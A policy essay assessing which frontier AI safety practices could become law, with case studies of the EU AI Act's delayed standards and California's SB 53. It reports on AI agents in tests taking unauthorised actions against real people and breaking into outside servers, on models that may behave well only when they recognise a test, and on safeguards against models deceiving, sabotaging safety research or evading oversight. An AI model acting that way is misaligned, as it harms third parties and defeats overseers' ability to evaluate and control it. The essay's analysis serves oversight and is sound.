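The main developers already let governments test their models. In the United States, CAISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But AISI can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the developers' goodwill.

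This practice therefore meets the criteria on use and cost, at least for the largest developers, and the EU has already given its AI Office a legal right of access. The Commons committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

A legal right of access could make things worse if companies that now help testers informally began to hand over only what the law required. Britain also has limited reach, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. It could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, though some developers might then release their models there late or not at all. I still think access is ready to become a legal duty, because without one the developer with the most to hide can refuse.

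### Dangerous-capability tests

Access is of limited use unless testers know what to measure. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government AI institutes, published its first guidance on this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The institutes set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

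The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. They should first define what they want to measure and check that the test measures it. They should then adjust prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can, a step called elicitation. Without this step, they may conclude that a model lacks an ability it merely didn't display. Evaluators should tune the prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and report results only from questions they kept separate. Otherwise they may measure how well they fitted the prompts to the test. They should also keep full logs and check whether any models scored well by cheating.

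All of this would help make results repeatable. However, the document covers only automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful better than an internet search would. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a regulator could use it to check whether someone ran a test competently, but not to decide whether the score indicated a dangerous model.

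NAAIMES also acknowledges several open questions. Nobody has settled whether a version of a test that uses less computing power still counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Evaluators can report when a model says it has recognised a test, but they can't yet measure how often it does so without saying anything. This problem is the most serious for a legislator, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a compulsory one.

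Members have begun work on some of these questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French proposal to start with light tests and do more only if the results could change a decision. Canada's institute wants evaluators to share as much as possible while withholding details that would help people misuse a model. The network plans to work on agents next.

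AI models are changing quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A law could already require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and give a regulator the results, along with the test method and its weaknesses. A duty to pass a particular test isn't ready, because an act that named a specific test would probably be out of date before it took effect.

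### Security of model weights

Legislators could require basic protection for model weights now. Measures such as limiting who can copy a file and recording who does are well understood, and the Pentagon already imposes a security standard on its contractors. Protecting weights from a determined foreign intelligence service is much less well understood.

The main difficulty is checking how well companies protect their weights, because they publish little about it, for good reason, and inspectors would need confidential access. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out three ways to organise this: standards that a government enforces on high-risk developers, a programme that approves developers for federal use, and an industry consortium that certifies its members. A fourth option leaves companies to regulate themselves with more government help. Approval for federal use looks the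 easiest to start because the government can set terms as a customer, but it wouldn't cover developers that don't want federal work. None of these options applies to developers who deliberately publish their weights.

### Secure test environments

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was one of several that acted beyond their tests in 2026. In July, AISI discovered that agents in its cyber security tests had taken unauthorised action against real people outside the tests. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents caused no real-world harm, but AISI considered the incident serious.

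AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before restarting them. It tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on these changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, although some security work remained.

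Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training after the year's incidents. OpenAI later stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

It is encouraging that a government institute and a rich company racing its competitors both stopped some of their most important work, then restarted it within weeks or a few months. Developers could therefore obey a regulator's order to stop testing without being ruined. But both paused only after something had gone wrong. If AISI's specialists could make such a mistake, smaller evaluators probably will too, and they may be unable to spare several teams to fix it.

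AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. A rule banning connections would have prevented the incident, but also some of the most realistic tests. An outcome duty with approved methods and a permit for connected tests, as in the worked example, fits the case better.

Legislators could impose such a duty before researchers understand why models misbehave. As AISI (2026) wrote in its later investigation of the incident, test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Legislators could already require that outcome, along with live monitoring and controls on internet access. The detailed technical standard isn't ready, and nobody outside AISI has much evidence yet that its new controls work.

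### AISI's plan for best practice

On 12 October, less than two weeks after announcing that most tests could resume, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a plan for developing better methods across the industry. It followed the prime minister's promise at the UN in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

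AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their models. It is particularly concerned that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model, and it calls new technical practices and controls for this the most urgent. The promises of 2023 and 2024 concentrated instead on testing models before release. A check just before release comes too late if an agent has already broken into somebody's servers during training or testing.

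AISI expects to draw on its three years of testing models to develop best practice with companies and other technical bodies. It says practices that work "could later inform formal technical standards", but that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", only to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort.

This is a sensible way to develop methods that nobody has perfected, and AISI has no power to mandate anything. Companies may also be more candid if they aren't threatened. But the approach is slow. After developers agree on a practice, a standards body still has to write it up and a legislature has to give it force, and each step can take years. AISI says the need is urgent, so it would make sense for legislators to impose the outcome duty first and let AISI's best practice become the approved way to meet it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee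 also wants law sooner. Five weeks after AISI's post, it identified weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models before release as another gap.

### Independent audit

Anthropic has undergone the most thorough outside examination of a frontier developer so far. METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company that automates its research may produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, benchmark scores and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

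METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark gave 1.9, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern, and arguably a safety concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR did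 at least have the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Other details from Bot Mutiny show how much control the company kept. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

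The terms of an audit can also vary a lot, even with the same company and evaluator. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had shown in an earlier review that it was willing to criticise Anthropic. That review, published in May, found that the company's case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey (METR, 2026).

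A statute could fix some of these problems by giving a regulator the unredacted report and stopping a company from narrowing an audit halfway through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions were worth accepting to get the public report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

A statute can't easily create more auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, which rules out many of the people who know most. METR spent eleven weeks on essentially one question at one developer. There is also no agreed standard to audit against. Cotra worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", and would rather have outside investigators produce evidence about risk and publish as much of it as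 they can.

Legislators could require the largest developers to give a qualified outside auditor access, with a full report going to the regulator and a redacted version to the public. Audits that end in a certificate of safety aren't ready, because no auditor can know enough to justify one.

### Safety cases and numerical risk thresholds

In a safety case, the developer must make a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information. Safety cases are already established in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). It calls full safety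 cases "an aspirational north star" and offers only early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and investigating misbehaviour by models. By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own procedures.

A practice that one company has used for only a few months is not ready to become a legal condition for training or release. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A law could still require developers to write safety cases and submit them to a regulator. That would expose weak reasoning and, after a few years, give the regulator examples to draw on when writing a standard.

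Numerical risk thresholds are the least ready. Somebody with authority has to choose a limit, such as "no more than a one in a million chance per year of a catastrophe", and the Commons committee rightly insists that this should be a government accountable to Parliament. Somebody also has to estimate whether a model is below the limit, which nobody can yet do reliably. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control even a few months ahead.

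The argument over Anthropic's own threshold is a warning, even though that threshold concerns the pace of research, which should be easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. If a law had set the limit at double the historical pace, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times that pace would have included values above and below the limit, and the company and the regulator could have gone to court with the same data.

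A threshold based on computing operations, like the one in SB 53, avoids this problem, but it only determines which developers a law covers and doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

### The verdicts side by side

| Practice | Verdict (author's judgement) | What a law could require now | Main obstacle to going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Ready | Prompt reports, including of break-ins that hurt nobody | Agreeing what counts as an incident |
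| Publication of safety frameworks | Ready | Publish a framework, follow it and explain changes | No agreed standard for the contents |
| Whistleblower protection | Ready | A ban on retaliation and a confidential channel to the regulator | Little evidence yet from AI companies |
| Access for state testers | Ready for the largest developers | Access before release | Limited reach over foreign developers |
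| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly ready | Run tests and give the regulator results and methods | No agreed pass mark, and models may recognise tests |
| Security of model weights | Partly ready | Basic protection, with confidential inspections | Defending against foreign states |
| Secure test environments | Partly ready | A duty to contain models, with internet controls and live monitoring | No proven technical standard |
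| Independent audit | Partly ready | Access for a qualified outsider and a full report to the regulator | Few auditors, and no standard to audit against |
| Safety cases | Not ready as a condition of training or release | A written safety argument for the regulator | No agreed way to judge the argument |
| Numerical risk thresholds | Not ready | Thresholds for countable things, such as computing operations | Nobody can reliably estimate the risk |

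## What happened when the EU set legal deadlines before the standards existed?

The EU had to move the deadlines. The AI Act of 2024 set the dates when duties for high-risk AI systems would start, but left most of the technical detail to unfinished harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies responsible, missed two deadlines for delivering them. In July 2026, nine days before the first of the duties were to start, the EU published a law postponing them by 16 months. By late October, only one of the standards had legal effect.

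It is often sensible to pass a law first and settle the details before commencement, but somebody has to finish them in time.

### How the Act divides the work

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as identifying people by their faces or screening job applicants. The rules apply mainly to "providers", the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own names.

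The Act's essential requirements are broad. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They also need a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what they sell. The Act doesn't specify, for example, how accurate hiring software must be or how to measure its accuracy. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, legislators expected technical experts to supply such details in standards and update them as methods improved.

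Companies don't have to use the standards, but following a cited one is safer because it brings the presumption of conformity. Some manufacturers of regulated products can also save money by assessing their own products instead of going to an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only when they have applied harmonised standards (or the Commission's substitute for them) covering all the Act's requirements for the system. They can't do so until those standards or the substitute exist.

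### From the request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for standards in ten areas by April 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI policy, lists risk management, data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity among them.

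Once JTC 21 has a complete draft, the national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which they collect comments and vote. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies normally vote again. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. It has no legal effect until the European Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the Act and cited it in the Official Journal.

So far one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 and the second vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' sales catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC had published it by 30 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 through a formal decision recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Getting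 from a complete draft to a citation took almost a year, on top of the time JTC 21 had spent writing it.

### Why the standards were late

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The Commission updated its request in June and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too.

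The original schedule was very optimistic. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards in ten areas of a technology that was changing fast. JTC 21 also had to start work before the law's requirements were final. According to the Commission's amended request, the 2023 version covered the areas in the Commission's proposal for an AI law. The final Act was not published until July 2024, only nine months before the first deadline.

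The committee couldn't save time by adopting an international standard either. ISO and IEC had published one on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. But according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new one.

AI is also hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that an AI system may behave differently on different occasions, depends heavily on its data, and can change over its lifetime, while methods for evaluating it are still immature. An AI system is also usually one component of something larger. The accuracy a hospital needs from a diagnostic tool, for example, depends partly on what its doctors do with the results, so general standards need to be supplemented by standards for particular uses.

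Nobody has established how much each of these problems contributed. The schedule alone would probably have caused a delay, because even EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years from request to citation. That standard covers company procedures, which are arguably the easiest of the ten areas to standardise.

CEN and CENELEC eventually adopted exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry* reports that a draft can now go straight to publication if it passes its public enquiry vote. This saves time, but national bodies lose the second vote, in which they could reject a badly corrected text. EN 18286 went through the second vote anyway. All the other standards were still in development in October, so CEN and CENELEC look very likely to miss the end-of-2026 target for most of them.

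The standards were late, and governments had also been slow to set up both the national authorities that would enforce the rules and the systems for approving outside assessors, according to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties. Even if JTC 21 had finished the standards on time, some countries would have had nobody ready to check compliance.

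### The Commission's fallback

The AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications as a substitute when harmonised standards fail to arrive or aren't good enough.

Springlex (2024), an unofficial online copy of the Act, includes the recital on when the Commission may write a substitute for a standard. Possible grounds are that the standards don't deal adequately with fundamental rights, don't match the request or are late. If a standard is late because of its technical complexity, the Commission should consider that before writing a substitute. Legislators thus wanted officials to be more patient when a committee's work is difficult than when its members are stalling, though outsiders may struggle to tell which is causing a delay.

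The missed deadlines gave the Commission a possible reason to write its own rules, but it let JTC 21 continue and proposed to postpone the duties. That may have been wise for accuracy or robustness, since Commission officials would have faced the same immature testing methods with fewer specialists. But they might have been able to write at least interim rules on keeping logs or giving instructions to users, which depend much less on new science. The Commission can still write its own rules, because the 2026 law left the article of the Act that allows this unchanged.

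### The proposal to wait for readiness

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains how the proposal would have changed the start dates. Once the Commission confirmed that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available, the duties would have started six months later for systems with sensitive uses and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

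This trigger would have spared companies from having to obey rules before they had the means to. It would have given JTC 21 only limited control over the law, because the Commission could have counted its own guidance or common specifications as adequate support and started the countdown without the committee. But companies would have learned their deadline only six or 12 months beforehand, and the Commission would have had to judge whether an incomplete set of standards was good enough.

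Business groups disagreed about the trigger. SME United, which represents small firms, thought the link to standards was necessary. Two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include large technology companies, wanted a delay but preferred fixed dates, and suggested the two that the Commission had proposed as a backstop.

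The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay, and campaign groups and members of the public questioned whether the timetable needed revising. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. I find that hard to accept, since it expected the postponement to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. People turned down for jobs or loans by high-risk systems would also wait longer for the Act's protection, and the savings estimate doesn't account for that.

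The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. According to Niestadt, they supported the general aim of solving the Act's implementation problems but opposed two proposed changes that would have reduced companies' duties.

One objection was to the Commission's plan to drop a registration requirement. A provider whose system has a sensitive use can decide that it isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The original Act required the provider to record such a system in an EU database. Without that record, a company could exempt itself from the rules and nobody outside would know to check. The authorities also objected to removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and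 instead requiring governments to encourage such training. They wanted strict limits on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health information, to detect bias.

### What the EU enacted

The trigger did not survive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced it with fixed dates.

| High-risk systems | Start date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
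|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the fixed dates as part of a compromise that negotiators reached in May 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 explains that the duties had to wait because the standards and national authorities were late, but it doesn't explain why the legislators rejected the trigger. They most likely wanted certainty. The recitals mention legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and fixed dates serve both aims better than a countdown that depends on a future decision.

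When the legislators dropped the trigger, they gave up only the chance that the duties would start earlier than the dates they chose. For sensitive uses, an earlier start would have required the Commission to confirm before June 2027 that support was ready. With one standard cited by October 2026, this was possible but not very likely. Fixed dates also mean that JTC 21 can no longer delay the duties just by working slowly, unless the legislators postpone them again. They have already postponed them once, which may tempt some companies to put off preparing.

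The data protection authorities got much of what they wanted. Providers must still register systems they judge not to be high-risk, though they have to submit less information than before. Companies must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. They can use sensitive data to look for bias only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

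The later start dates also exempt more systems. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Providers update AI products often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but there will be arguments about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

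The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Companies had known about the political deal since May, but until the summer careful providers still had to prepare for an August deadline that they expected to be postponed. Those that had spent the most on preparation benefited least from the delay.

### What following EN 18286 proves

EN 18286 sets requirements for the quality management systems of AI system providers in any sector. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system. The presumption has little practical use yet because Article 17 won't apply to high-risk systems until December 2027, but companies can now build their procedures around a settled text.

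A company that follows EN 18286 can have a thorough procedure for testing its software and still sell software that tests show to be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) points out that EN 18286 also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cyber security. But the standard requires procedures for these, and following it doesn't prove that a particular system meets the Act's separate requirements on each. An authority that finds a dangerous system can still act against its provider.

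CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. As of October, the rest was still in development, including the standards on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. These standards would help most in deciding whether a system is safe to use.

If the next standards move at the same speed as EN 18286, any draft that enters public enquiry after mid-December 2026 will come too late for the start of the duties for sensitive uses. Drafts that skip the second vote could move faster. But if the Commission cites a standard in November 2027, companies would have only a few weeks to adopt it. Under the recitals, the Commission should have support in place "in due time", but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. Without that support, providers would have to interpret the Act for themselves, as they would have done in August 2026, or the Commission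 would have to write common specifications in a hurry.

The 2026 law also requires the Commission to request additional standards to help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. According to the recitals, these should build on the harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited for the AI Act, so most of them have to wait until JTC 21 finishes its current list.

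### General-purpose models have a code instead

The EU treated general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. Providers' duties began in August 2025, as planned, although no harmonised standards existed for these models. The Commission still hadn't requested any by October 2026. Providers can use the code of practice until a standard exists.

The code took far less time to write than JTC 21 has spent on its standards, partly because its drafters could consult developers and campaigners without needing to win a vote of national standards bodies. The code also only has to suit a few companies, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of very different products. The code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard, although the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the two as comparable practical tools.

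The 2026 law moved codes slightly further from being law. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which legislators considered unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now only has to publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

A text written quickly can also leave a lot to interpret. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on just one of the code's commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. Companies have to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. The report adds a detailed checklist for doing so. It concentrates on this part of the commitment because the Commission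 thinks it most needs clarification.

The Commission could start enforcing the duties without waiting for standards. EUbusiness's *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August. For general-purpose models, only the Commission can enforce the duties, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

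*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Such a case would be the first real test of whether a broad duty and a code are enough to hold a developer responsible. The Act's research exemption might be a bigger obstacle than the lack of a standard, because some lawyers argue that it covers the testing in which the incidents occurred.

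The EU's experience therefore suggests that a legislature can bring duties into force before standards exist if companies have something else to follow and a regulator is ready to enforce the duties. The high-risk rules had neither in August 2026. A code of practice is a temporary solution, but it may have to last for years. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and they took as long as EN 18286, the first would gain legal effect in mid-2030.

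### The Ombudsman's request for more openness

The delays have drawn attention to how JTC 21 works. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the technology industry dominates the committees writing Europe's AI standards. Of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. These figures don't show that industry got the text it wanted, and companies employ many of the people who understand the technology. But standards on data quality or human oversight affect people's rights, and civil society representatives are unlikely to win many arguments about them with so few members.

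Outsiders can't easily follow those arguments. The group complained to the European Commission that the standards bodies published neither minutes nor a list of participants, and that extensive confidentiality rules bound participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, which participants hear about at the start of every meeting. That is a weak answer, since reminding participants of the code doesn't inform anyone else.

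The group then took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the committees to publish their minutes and working documents, and the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry with a letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so her inquiry concerned how the Commission supervises them.

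The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and let the European Ombudsman's office inspect documents. In May the Ombudsman asked for a meeting. On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the bodies that write harmonised standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission doesn't appear to have responded publicly by early December. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply, but the Commission has some influence over the standards bodies because it writes the requests for standards and decides whether to cite the resulting standards.

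Experts may speak more frankly, and companies may share more about their products, if some committee work stays private. More consultation could also slow work that is already late. Publishing participants' employers and a short record of decisions would avoid most of these problems. The Commission would need to act soon for this to make much difference, because JTC 21 is now writing the standards that most affect people's rights.

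## How did company safety frameworks become law in California and New York?

California and New York passed laws requiring developers to write and follow a safety framework, a document the leading developers had already promised to publish. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. In both states, legislators first passed a stricter bill that the governor would not accept as it stood.

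### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed to be able to turn such a model off (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and give the attorney general the full report on request, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

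Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it applied strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

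Newsom then asked a group of AI researchers and other experts for advice. In June they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), with principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". The report favoured more transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's annual audits, shutdown duty and liability for harm.

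SB 53 doesn't really answer the veto's first objection. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and its heaviest duties also depend on a company's revenue, so a small firm with a dangerous specialised model escapes them. It doesn't distinguish between safe and risky uses either. But it requires less of the companies it covers, and a badly drawn threshold matters less when crossing it means publishing documents rather than facing audits and liability. The third objection did shape the law, which is largely a way of collecting the evidence Newsom said was missing.

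### What SB 53 requires

Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must report serious incidents and publish a basic report on each new model. Only "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenues, must have a safety framework (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025).

The act lists the topics a framework must cover and leaves the content to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, and how it reviews those protections before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, incident response, and the danger that a model used internally might evade oversight.

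A framework must also describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. This is much weaker than incorporation by reference, because the act names no standard or edition, and a company could comply by explaining that it had considered a standard and adopted none of it. But if a company writes in its framework that it follows a particular standard, it must do so, because the act requires it to comply with its own framework. In effect the company, not the act, incorporates the standard. This at least avoids the problem of outdated editions, and companies can add better standards to their frameworks as committees finish them.

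Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe any outside involvement in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send Cal OES a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. The public doesn't see these summaries. The act also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

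Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people covered by the whistleblower rules in California's AI law. The special protections now cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymised annual reports on what whistleblowers disclose, according to the National Law Review.

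The same fine, up to $1 million per violation, applies to a late incident report, a misleading statement and a failure to follow the framework. A company at the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue per violation.

### Could a court enforce a company's own promise?

One of OpenAI's commitments was in dispute within weeks of SB 53 taking effect in January 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. SB 53 now legally requires OpenAI to keep this previously voluntary commitment.

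In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but as a precaution treated it as if it did, "activating the associated safeguards", according to the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour, and had therefore broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report.

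If the attorney general took such a case to court, a judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. The statute wouldn't settle this, because the legislature never wrote or approved the sentence. Judges tend to read unclear rules in a company's favour when a penalty is at stake, so OpenAI's reading would have a fair chance even if most outsiders read the text differently. The judge might also have to decide whether a "clarification" in a model's safety report is really a change to the framework, which the company would have to publish separately with reasons. The act excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no similar excuse for breaking the framework itself.

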